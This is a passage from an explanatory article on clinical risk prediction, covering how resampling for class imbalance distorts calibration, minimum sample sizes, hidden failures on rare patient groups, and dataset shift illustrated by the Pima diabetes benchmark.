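Balancing the data does not change the order of patients, so a 50% threshold on the balanced model flags the same people as a 4% threshold on the original. Sensitivity rises sharply after balancing, but lowering the original model's threshold would have had the same effect in a few seconds. A developer could easily mistake the rise for better learning. If the developer also keeps the default 50% threshold after balancing, they have set k, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, to 24 without considering it.

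The distortion is dangerous when someone treats the predicted risk as a real probability. If a clinic decided that a 5% risk justifies a blood test and used the balanced model's predictions, it would test everyone with a true risk above about 0.2%, which is probably almost every patient. The clinic would tell a patient with a true risk of 1% that it was 20%.

### What the tests found

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described the distortion from undersampling in 2015. Among people who build clinical models, the critique largely began with van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They used only logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors much as QRISK3 does. Their ovarian data came from 3,369 premenopausal women, and the models used each woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths projecting inside it.

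The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether or not the researchers balanced the data, but balancing made the predicted risks too high. They measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds so that the average risk is correct. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. In the training data, 19.2% of tumours were malignant, so balancing should multiply the odds by 4.2 and give an intercept of about −ln(4.2), or −1.44. The measured intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50 after balancing, compared with 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression without it. Used as probabilities, the inflated risks had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, which means that referring nobody would have been better.

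The researchers also simulated 24 situations that varied in the number of patients, the number of predictors and the rate of disease. Balancing did not raise the median AUC in any of them.

Logistic regression copes well with rare outcomes, though, so it may have little to gain from balancing. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to more flexible methods. They simulated 18 situations, with 2,000 datasets in each, and combined six learning methods with four ways of resampling. Wherever cases were in the minority, models trained on resampled data almost always overestimated risk, and on average none was better calibrated than the models trained on the original data. Random forests (which average many decision trees) often stayed well calibrated in the simulations when combined with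 random oversampling, but they overestimated risk in the study's one real dataset, on deaths among intensive-care patients.

Their results for ranking were less uniform. At 2% prevalence, undersampling raised the AUC of a support vector machine (a method that looks for a boundary between the two groups) from 0.71 to 0.84, and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. Plain logistic regression reached 0.84 on the same data with no resampling. The simulated data probably suited logistic regression, so its lead might be smaller in practice. Still, a developer whose model needs resampling to work should first check whether a simpler model performs as well without it.

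Andersen and colleagues ran the broadest test on real patients, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 people. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them and change only the mix of cases and non-cases. The tasks included predicting deaths from sepsis, narrowed heart arteries and undiagnosed diabetes. The diabetes task is the closest to a check-up, since its models used facts such as age, waist size, blood pressure, sleep and smoking. These are the results for XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

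| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 |
| Random oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 |
| Random undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 |

The theory predicts an intercept of −ln(24), or −3.18, and random oversampling and undersampling both gave intercepts close to that. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so lower is better. When 4% of people have the disease, giving everyone a risk of 4% would score about 0.04. The oversampled model's score was about four times as high, even though it ranked people as well as before.

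Across all the datasets, AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Some cases were worse. AutoGluon, a program that tries many kinds of model and combines them, had an AUC of 0.84 on the diabetes data, but SMOTE cut it to 0.73, and changing the threshold cannot undo that loss.

A model can be poorly calibrated even without resampling. One model that predicted deaths from heart disease in people with prediabetes had a calibration intercept of −3.30 with no resampling. About 3% of those patients died, so balancing the classes would cause a similar distortion. The original model may already have used class weights, although Andersen and colleagues do not say so.

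### The case for resampling

The best evidence for resampling comes from the largest of the ten datasets, which contained 3.7 million blood glucose readings from American intensive-care units. The task was to predict dangerously low readings, which made up 1.85% of the total. Undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91. Andersen and colleagues suggest that removing most of the normal readings helped the trees split the data at better points.

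Undersampling still left a large training set here because there were about 68,000 low readings. It improved the ranking overall, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged readings are true cases at each level of sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. This suggests that the ranking became worse among the readings with the highest predicted risk. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118. A check-up model will rarely have anything like 68,000 cases, so this result applies only weakly to check-ups.

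A second defence of balancing is that the distortion is easy to reverse. Balancing multiplies the odds by 24, so the developer can divide them by 24, which turns 19.5% back into 1%. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction of this kind and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. It generally repaired the calibration and left the AUC the same. But a developer who balances the data and then corrects the risks usually just gets the result that the original data would have given.

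The formula also fails for SMOTE, because the synthetic patients it adds change the second ratio in Bayes' theorem as well as the first. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried the formula with SMOTE on five public datasets, one of them medical, and the average calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. In the diabetes results above, SMOTE shifted the intercept to only −1.81, so dividing the odds by 24 would leave them about four times too low. A patient with a true risk of 5% would get an estimate of roughly 1.3% and would probably be missed because of the correction.

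Recalibration is a more reliable repair. The developer sets aside some patients with the natural mix of cases, compares their predicted risks with their outcomes and fits a curve that corrects the predictions. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always work, but their version adjusted only the overall level of risk. In their simulations at 2% prevalence, oversampling also made XGBoost's risks too extreme, with differences in log-odds between patients about four times too large. Platt scaling, a common form of recalibration, corrects this spread as well as the level. When Liu applied it to models trained with SMOTE, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 for models trained without resampling.

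That comparison is a little unfair because Liu does not report how the original models would have performed after the same recalibration. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after recalibration, partly because 30% of the training data was held back to fit the recalibration curve.

Liu also argues that SMOTE harms calibration only slightly and that class weights barely affect it. But four of the five datasets had no more than about three negative cases for each positive one, so there was little imbalance to correct. The models were also all built from decision trees, which respond to weights less predictably than logistic regression does. Both findings are therefore weak evidence about logistic regression for a disease with 4% prevalence.

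Developers can also partially balance the data. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal numbers of cases and non-cases, but they acknowledge that a ratio such as one case to four non-cases might do less harm. By the formula, raising the share of cases from 4% to 20% multiplies the odds by 6, compared with 24 for equal numbers, so a true risk of 1% still becomes an estimate of 5.7%.

The last argument is that some tasks need only a ranking. A clinic that can do 200 blood tests a week might invite the 200 people with the highest scores, and it would not matter if every score were inflated. Resampling is then useful only if it improves the order. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, so it can clearly help weaker methods. In their own tests, which also included strong methods such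 as random forests, SMOTE beat no resampling on AUC in 49.7% of comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. It also lowered the AUC of TabPFN-3.5, a recent neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial data tables, by a median of 0.017.

Resampling may improve fairness between social groups. *Machine learning performance for a small dataset* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random oversampling did so in a model of complications after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Intharah and colleagues found five health-care studies that compared gaps in fairness with and without oversampling, and four of them reported smaller gaps with it. This is a reason to test oversampling for check-ups, though five studies are limited evidence.

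### Results that look too good

Many papers report far larger gains from resampling, but some of those gains come from resampling too early. Developers should set aside the test patients first and resample only the rest. Otherwise, copies of a test patient, or invented patients based on one, can end up in the training data, and the model is then partly tested on patients whose data it was trained on. Intharah and colleagues read 110 medical and other applications of resampling in full and found this mistake in 46. They also cite a review by Vandewiele and colleagues of more than 20 studies on preterm birth, whose nearly perfect results fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before resampling.

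In 46 of the 110 papers, the researchers had also resampled the test data, which makes false alarms look much rarer than they will be in use. The diabetes score described earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. On a test set in which half the people have diabetes, 76% of those it flags would have the disease, compared with 11.8% at a real check-up. A clinic reading such a paper should first check the share of positive cases in the test data.

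Only two of the 110 papers assessed calibration, and only nine compared resampling with class weights or a different threshold. For check-ups, a sensible default is to train on the original data and choose the threshold by weighing harms. A developer who wants to resample should have to show that it improves the ranking of patients in test data that has not been resampled, and should then recalibrate the model.

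### When the number itself is too low

None of these methods helps if there are too few cases to learn from, because the model then overfits, treating chance patterns as risk factors. Suppose a model is trained on 25 positive cases and 31 traits, each of which occurs in 4% of people and is unrelated to the disease. On average, one of the 25 people will have any given trait, but there is about an 8% chance that three or more will, which makes the trait look at least three times as common among people with the disease. This would probably happen by chance for two or three of the 31 traits, and the model would raise the predicted risk of everyone who has them. With 1,800 cases, a coincidence of that size would practically never happen.

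Having few cases also adds to the instability that Barreñada and colleagues measured in individual risk estimates, because a different 25 patients would have produced different chance patterns in the data.

Training data may contain no cases of an uncommon form of a disease. If 2% of people with diabetes have an unusual form, such as the slow autoimmune type that can appear in thin adults, a dataset with 50 diabetes cases has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A dataset with 400 cases would contain only about eight. Oversampling can only copy existing patients, and SMOTE can only interpolate between them, so neither can add a form of the disease that is missing from the data. A model that has learned to associate diabetes with excess weight will assign low risks to thin patients with the autoimmune type.

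Undersampling balances the data by discarding patients without the disease, which can leave too few patients to fit a model reliably. In a simulation by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues with 2,500 patients, 24 predictors and 1% prevalence, undersampling left about 25 people with the disease and 25 without, and ordinary logistic regression often could not produce a stable result. Carriero and colleagues ask developers to consider whether it is ethical to discard so many patients' data for what may be a small gain.

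### How many cases are enough?

The traditional rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive cases per parameter, which is a number the model has to estimate, such as a weight. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, proposed replacing it with a formula based on how much overfitting a developer will tolerate. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* sets out the later version's three criteria. The sample must be large enough to limit overfitting of the weights, keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit, and estimate the overall rate of disease precisely. The developer calculates the sample size each criterion requires and uses the largest.

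For a model of a rare disease, the limit on overfitting usually demands the most people. The formula is

n = p ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where n is the number of people, p is the number of parameters and R² measures how much of the outcome the model should explain. S is the shrinkage factor, the fraction of each weight that should hold up in new patients. The usual target is 0.9, which allows for about 10% overfitting.

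Take a diabetes model with ten parameters and 4% prevalence. This version of R² cannot exceed 0.285 at that prevalence, and a cautious developer might expect to reach 15% of the maximum, or 0.043. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* makes the same 15% assumption in its simulations. The calculation is then

n = 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0487) ≈ 2,053 people

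of whom about 82 would have diabetes. At 20% prevalence, the same assumptions give 898 people and 180 cases. The model of the rarer disease needs fewer cases but more than twice as many people, and it needs about eight cases per parameter instead of 18, so no single rule of thumb fits both.

By this standard, the American diabetes data, which cover 45,431 adults, are enough for a model with about 220 parameters, even though only 4% of the adults had the disease. The data therefore had no shortage of cases for resampling to correct.

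The formula gives a minimum, and it applies to regression models. XGBoost and neural networks in effect estimate far more parameters and probably need more patients. For eight predictors at 2% prevalence and a high expected AUC, Carriero and colleagues calculated a minimum of 1,797 people, only about 36 of them cases. When they repeatedly drew datasets of that size, the calibration of the resulting models still varied widely, even without resampling. Developers seem to neglect such calculations; one systematic review is titled *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*.

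### Fifty-three deaths in Ho Chi Minh City

The Vietnamese heart-failure study had both kinds of scarcity. Hoang and colleagues followed 572 patients admitted to Cho Ray Hospital in 2024 and 2025, of whom 53 died there. They built six models from 31 predictors, which is 1.7 deaths per predictor. With the same 15% assumption as before, the formula gives a required sample of about 3,900 patients, including 360 deaths. Stronger predictors would lower that requirement, but it would still be far above 572 patients.

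Hoang and colleagues used 429 patients to build their models and kept 143 for testing, 13 of whom died. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.757 to 0.922). An older seven-item score, GWTG-HF, had an AUC of 0.817 (0.671 to 0.926). The difference could easily be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

The random forest flagged 11 of the 13 patients who died, a sensitivity of 84.6%. The older score flagged 12. With only 13 deaths, the 95% interval for the random forest's sensitivity runs from about 58% to 96%, so the model could miss anywhere from 4% to 42% of deaths. A hospital could not tell from these figures which tool misses fewer patients.

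Hoang and colleagues had also combined SMOTE with class weights, and all six models overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91. Giving every patient the average risk would have produced better Brier scores than theirs. The older score had an intercept of −0.10 and the best Brier score of the seven. When the researchers reduced the correction or recalibrated the models, calibration improved and the ranking hardly changed. They resampled only the training data and reported all these weaknesses, but this care could not make up for having so few deaths in the data.

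These were seriously ill hospital patients, so the figures do not carry over to check-ups, but the same arithmetic applies. A clinic that does 1,000 check-ups a year and gives everyone a blood test would find about 40 people with undiagnosed diabetes, the same as the number of deaths available to build the Vietnamese models. It would need two years of data to reach the minimum for a ten-parameter model and much longer for one with 31. In the meantime, it would probably do better to recalibrate an existing score, which means estimating one or two numbers from its own patients instead of dozens.

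## Can a model with good test scores still miss the sickest patients?

Even with plenty of cases, a developer can normally test a model only on the kinds of patient in the data. Developers usually set aside some records at random, often 10% to 15%, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the patients they set aside. Both sets come from the same records, so a kind of patient who is rare in the training data will be just as rare in the test data.

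Suppose eight of the 400 people with diabetes in the earlier example are thin adults with the slow autoimmune type, and the model misses all eight. If it finds 320 of the other 392, its sensitivity is still 80%. A random 15% sample of the records would contain about one of the eight, which is too few to show that the model misses this group.

Data cleaning can make patients with extreme readings even rarer in the data. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* used hospital records that listed some blood glucose readings as 99,999, an obvious error. The researchers removed values beyond three times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the readings) and replaced them with estimates, but they warn that some of the removed values may have been real. If the middle half ran from 110 to 150 mg/dL, the usual form of this rule would remove everything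 above 270, including a true reading of 300 from someone with severe diabetes.

### Treated and untreated collapsed lungs

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to the problem of good average performance concealing poor performance on a group of patients. One of its examples is a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

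In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for those patients but only 0.77 for the others, so it had probably learned in part to detect the drain. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. With so many treated cases in the data, the overall score depended mostly on patients who no longer needed the diagnosis.

A check-up model could go wrong in the same way if its positive cases included people already diagnosed with diabetes. Their records contain prescriptions and repeat blood tests that wouldn't be in the records of someone with undiagnosed diabetes.

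### Tests on generated patients

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models on patients who were not in the records. They trained the models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care readings, using two public datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 records, 13.2% of them deaths) and eICU (30,681 records, 11.5% deaths). The main comparison covers three models trained on MIMIC-III: logistic regression; an LSTM, which is a neural network that reads measurements in time order; and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

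The researchers created each test patient by taking the record of a real survivor with healthy readings and moving one or more vital signs into a dangerous range. They left the others unchanged. They made 177,507 cases this way, nearly all from five original records. They counted a model as correct if it gave a dangerously ill patient a risk of death above its threshold of about 22%.

| Generated patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
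|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% right | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in a dangerous range | 6.2% right | 45.7% | 69.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries, but the six figures in the table average 36.5% detected, or 63.5% missed. The models did a little better on 12 cases in which the patient gradually deteriorated, detecting 44% on average.

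The channel-wise LSTM barely reacted to low blood oxygen or abnormal glucose. It assigned a risk near zero to 15 cases of severe brain injury, as measured by the Glasgow Coma Scale, but a 58% risk to one moderate case. A transformer, a newer kind of neural network, responded to more of the vital signs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

Pias and colleagues tried balancing the training data with SMOTE, the related method AdaSyn, and class weights, but all three still left large blind spots. With SMOTE, the LSTM assigned low risks to patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures or blood pressures. The data contained few such readings for these methods to copy or blend.

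The researchers also trained models to predict five-year cancer survival, using American registry data on 248,751 cases of breast cancer and 205,555 of lung cancer. Their neural network for breast cancer correctly classified 48.9% of the generated cases. It never raised an alert for tumour size alone, but it flagged at least 90% of patients who had a combination of a very large tumour, many affected lymph nodes and the highest tumour grade. The lung cancer network did better, raising alerts for 80% of cases in which tumour size varied and 93% of those in which lymph nodes varied.

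### Why a straight line fails at one end

Very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous, so a graph of risk against breathing rate is U-shaped. Basic logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so its predicted log-odds of death follow a straight line as breathing rate increases.

Suppose a model's log-odds of death change linearly with breathing rate, and it gives a patient who takes 16 breaths a minute a 2% risk and a patient who takes 40 a 30% risk. The log-odds rise from −3.89 to −0.85, or by 0.127 for each extra breath a minute. For a patient who takes only six breaths a minute, the model gives log-odds of −5.16, a risk of 0.6%. It therefore rates someone who is barely breathing as safer than a healthy patient who takes 16 breaths a minute. With a negative weight on breathing rate, the model would detect slow breathing but miss fast breathing.

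The logistic regression in the study used the minimum, average and maximum of each vital sign. Using all three helps little when a sign stays steady, because they are then nearly equal.

A developer can easily repair this fault by replacing the line with a spline, a smooth curve that is made of joined pieces and can rise at both ends. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used a spline for blood pressure in a logistic model of death after a stroke, where the relationship is also U-shaped. The model's AUC was 0.794, at least as high as those of their neural network and tree-based models. But the data must still include patients at both ends to determine the curve's shape. The LSTM could have learned a U-shaped relationship for every vital sign but learned one only for systolic blood pressure.

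### How much do the generated patients prove?

The study's weakest part is its labels. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the intensive-care cases, and the researchers labelled the other 177,489 by comparing the readings with normal ranges. Nobody knows how many such patients would have died. A patient with one abnormal sign and otherwise healthy readings may well have a risk below 22%, in which case the model was right not to raise an alert.

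The breast cancer labels are harder to defend. The researchers expected an alert for any tumour of grade 2 or above, and criticised the network for flagging only 6.7% of the test cases they had made by changing the tumour grade to 4 in survivors' records. Yet of the 3,002 real patients in the registry with grade 4 tumours, 2,362 (79%) survived. The network raised an alert only when predicted survival fell below 71%, so a prediction of 79%, matching the registry, would have raised no alert and counted as a failure.

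Whether a model misses the sickest patients also depends on the risk threshold, which the researchers set at 22% by balancing error rates. That threshold implies that a missed death is only about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The channel-wise LSTM gave patients with severe hypothermia risks of 1% to 8%, so a threshold of 5% would have caught some of them. No threshold helps when the predicted risk doesn't respond at all to a measurement, as with this model and blood glucose.

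Many of the generated patients were also very unlike the training data. Their Wasserstein distance from the training data, which reflects how far one set of values would have to shift to match another, was 33.4 for cases with several abnormal signs, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary test set. Some cases are medically odd, such as a patient who breathes dangerously slowly for two days while every other reading stays healthy.

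Pias and colleagues accept that poor results were "somewhat expected" for this reason, but they argue that the failures are still unacceptable in clinical use because such patients could arrive at a real hospital. This is a good reason to run the tests, but 66% is not an estimate of how many real patients a hospital would miss. The researchers spread their cases across the dangerous ranges without matching how often each condition occurs, and they tested models from the research literature rather than products that hospitals buy. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, nevertheless presents the figure as the share of critical injuries in hospitals that would go unnoticed. The researchers' code is public, but independent replications are hard to find.

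The most convincing results don't depend on the death labels, because a doctor can tell without them that predicted risk should not fall when vital signs become dangerous. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels at once, logistic regression lowered its predicted risk in every case. The LSTM raised it in about two-thirds of cases, and the channel-wise LSTM raised it in over 90%.

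### Checking the direction of an effect

A developer can routinely test for this by changing one fact about a patient and checking that the predicted risk moves the right way. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a score that ranks patients for liver transplants. They simulated 1,000 patients and compared each one's predictions with and without liver cancer. For some patients, the score predicted longer survival with cancer. This can happen because the score uses separate formulas for people with and without cancer, and nothing keeps the two consistent.

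The method also specifies how many changes to test. If a developer makes 299 random, realistic changes to a patient's data and none produces the wrong result, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would.

Developers can instead build the rule into the model during training, for example by forbidding the predicted risk from falling as the number of cigarettes rises. Cheon and colleagues explain that this is difficult for anything complicated because medical facts change together, the right answer for the altered patient is usually unknown, and training methods can't enforce every realistic combination. A simple rule can also be wrong. For example, "risk rises with breathing rate" is false for slow breathing. A model that ignores glucose would also satisfy a rule that predicted risk must never fall as glucose rises, because the rule doesn't require the risk to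 rise.

### Finding the groups a model misses

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking at the cases the model missed, and directional tests would not have exposed it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare this kind of review with two other approaches. In one, experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. In a set of hip X-rays, this showed that a model with 98.1% sensitivity overall found only 90% of subtle fractures. The set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The experts' list can also omit a subtype that nobody has thought of.

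The third approach is to have software group similar cases and then look for groups with many errors. In the chest X-rays, 84% of the collapsed lungs in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. The same method found nothing useful in X-rays of bones and joints. All three approaches need someone to recognise what the missed patients have in common, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records available to developers often don't contain that information.

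Software can also search for flaws by sending invented patients to the model. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models. In eight of them, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group, enough to turn 20% into about 8%. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, including every audit of the eight models with an underestimated group. It also reported many trivial problems, and 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a predefined test. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so a clinic could run such an audit cheaply. But the planted flaws were large, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra listed the three types to look for. An audit of predictions alone also can't reveal a group whose real outcomes are worse than its recorded data suggest.

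### Refusing to score unfamiliar patients

A model can also be built to give no prediction for some patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a hospital model that estimates every hour a patient's risk of soon developing sepsis. COMPOSER first compares the patient's data with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the patient is more unusual than at least 95% of the examples in each set, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

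The sepsis model by Shashikumar and colleagues can label a patient indeterminate instead of predicting their risk. In tests on 515,720 patients, it withheld about 8% of hourly predictions for patients with sepsis and 20% for the others. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant prediction withheld. Withholding predictions mainly reduced false alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one, and if staff do nothing in either case, the label doesn't prevent missed cases.

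At a check-up the next step is clearer, because the clinic can give the blood test to a patient who is unlike those in the training data. A patient who resembles them is a harder problem. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain is not an unusual image, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that methods based on distance from the training data struggle with subtle differences.

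### A test set for a check-up tool

Check-up tools use one set of measurements rather than 48 hours of them, so the intensive-care failure rates don't apply to them, but the testing methods do. A test set should start with real patients, including enough positive cases in each group that clinicians consider important. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 62 positive cases. If 4% of adults have diabetes and 2% of those have the unusual type, finding 62 people with that type means testing about 77,500 adults.

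Few developers can do that, so clinicians should also write test cases for patients in rare and dangerous situations. For a diabetes or heart disease tool, these might include the following.

| Test patient | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Two people who differ only in that one smokes | Give the smoker a higher risk of heart disease |
| A thin woman with constant thirst and unexplained weight loss | Send her for a diabetes test whatever her score |
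| A man whose cholesterol result is missing | Ask for the result or show the range of possible risks |
| A height of 1.75 typed into a box for centimetres | Reject the entry |
| A patient older than anyone in the training data | Decline to give a score and refer the patient to a clinician |

Software often replaces a missing result with a normal value, so its handling of missing results should be tested separately. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested an alternative on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard clinical scores. The software calculated the highest and lowest score a patient could have and requested a missing fact only if it could change the decision. It was right 99.4% of the time, the same as when it requested every missing fact, with about half as many requests.

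Clinicians should agree on the expected results before anyone runs the model, and withhold some of the test cases from the developer. Otherwise the developer can adjust the model until it passes the test cases, and it may still fail on patients who differ only slightly from them.

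## Do the training data still describe the patients who will be seen?

A model that handles rare and dangerous cases correctly can still be wrong about ordinary patients if its training data came from a different place or decade. Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the patients it is used on. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, warn that predicted risks are more likely to be inaccurate when the two differ in patient mix, disease rate, or how and when staff took measurements. The direction of the difference determines whether the clinic gets more missed cases or more false alarms.

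| What differs | More misses when | More false alarms when |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The disease is more common at the clinic than in the training data | It is rarer at the clinic |
| Patient mix | The clinic sees more people from groups whose risk the model understates | It sees more people whose risk the model overstates |
| Measurement or coding | Readings of a risk factor come out lower than before, or the model no longer recognises its code | Readings come out higher |
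| Treatment | High-risk patients in the training data had protective care that the clinic's patients lack | Care has improved since the data were collected |

Blood pressure is usually lower at home than in a clinic, so a formula built on clinic readings will understate risk if patients enter home readings. Diagnosis codes can also change overnight, as they did when American hospitals replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 in October 2015. A model that relies on the old diabetes code will find no diabetes in newer records.

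Treatment can also make a condition look less dangerous than it is in the training data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. A clinic that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would send home patients with asthma, the group that such care had protected.

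### The Pima women

The best-known diabetes benchmark in machine learning differs from a check-up population in nearly all these respects. It describes 768 women aged 21 or over from the Gila River Indian Community near Phoenix, Arizona. The community's members call themselves Akimel O'odham, but researchers have long called them Pima. Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traces the data to a US government study that began in 1965 and invited every resident aged five or over for an examination about every two years. The researchers stayed for decades because the community had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes of any population defined by where it lives. In 1990 an engineering laboratory at Johns Hopkins University donated the benchmark, an extract from the study's data, to a public repository.

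In that extract, 268 of the 768 women (34.9%) have diabetes, so the odds are 268 to 500. At 4% prevalence they are 1 to 24. If prevalence were the only difference, a model that fitted the Pima women would overstate the odds at a check-up by

(268 ÷ 500) ÷ (1 ÷ 24) ≈ 13

Balancing the training data causes the same distortion. A person with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of 11.5%, and a clinic with a 5% threshold would test everyone whose true risk was above 0.4%. The clinic would miss few cases but raise a great many false alarms.

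The error is more dangerous when the disease is more common at the clinic than in the training data. Suppose a clinic uses a model fitted to a population with 4% prevalence in a town where 11% of adults have undiagnosed diabetes. The model would predict about a third of the true odds. For a patient with a true risk of 12%, it would predict odds of 0.045 instead of 0.136, which corresponds to a risk of 4.3%. With a 5% threshold, the clinic would miss every case among people whose true risk is between 5% and 13.6%. At Gila River, the same model would give a woman with a 35% risk an estimate of about 4%.

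Training data and future patients differ in more than prevalence. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the original researchers, who wanted to forecast diabetes within five years, left out some examinations. Doctors diagnosed diabetes within six months of 75% of those examinations. The data therefore omit many of the people a check-up most needs to find, those who already have the disease or are about to develop it.

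The predictors don't suit a check-up either. One is blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, and the researchers diagnosed diabetes when the result of that same test reached 200 mg/dl. A clinic that had given its patients the test could identify who had diabetes that day without a model.

The description file for the *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, 1990) lists no missing values. Yet 374 of the women have an insulin level of exactly zero, and some have a body mass index of zero. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) concludes that the zeros probably stand for missing values, and *A Unified Three-Stage Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Detection* (2026) replaces them with the median. But *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025)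 describes them as "not NA placeholders", meaning they don't mark missing data. A model that treats the zeros as real readings partly learns which women had no insulin test in Arizona decades ago, a pattern that a clinic has no reason to expect among its own patients.

Researchers still use the dataset heavily. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the original repository page is no longer available, but a copy circulates on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The 2026 diabetes framework calls the data the "canonical reference point" for comparison with earlier work, and *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning*, from the same year, notes that many earlier models relied mainly on it. The title of a December 2024 paper, *Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Prediction of Diabetes Among Female Population Using PIMA Dataset*, suggests a much wider population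 than 768 women from one community.

It is also unclear whether all this work has improved prediction much. The first published model, in 1988, had a sensitivity and specificity of 76% on 192 women. *An XGBoost-based predictive framework for diabetes mellitus multi-classification* lists later results ranging from about 70% to 99% accuracy. One XGBoost model on the Pima data scored 74.1%. With the 1988 sensitivity and specificity, about 63% of women flagged in the Pima data would have diabetes, compared with 12% of those flagged at a check-up where prevalence was 4%.

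Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, complain that papers on the Pima data often ignore this. In their own tests on 2,468 people from 12 tribes, logistic regression found 65% of people with hypertension, 45% of those with diabetes and only 2% of those with narrowed leg arteries. The prevalence of these conditions was 38%, 26% and 4%, respectively. They blame the misses on low prevalence and the false positives it brings, but false positives don't affect sensitivity, the share of cases found. The misses are more likely due to a default 50% threshold, and a lower one would have found more cases.

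### Heart patients from the 1980s and intensive care from 2001

The Cleveland heart disease data are about as old and as popular. The original study appeared in 1986. The data cover 303 patients whom doctors had referred to the Cleveland Clinic for an X-ray examination of the heart arteries, and 139 of them (46%) had coronary artery disease. Most people who come for a check-up are not suspected of having it.

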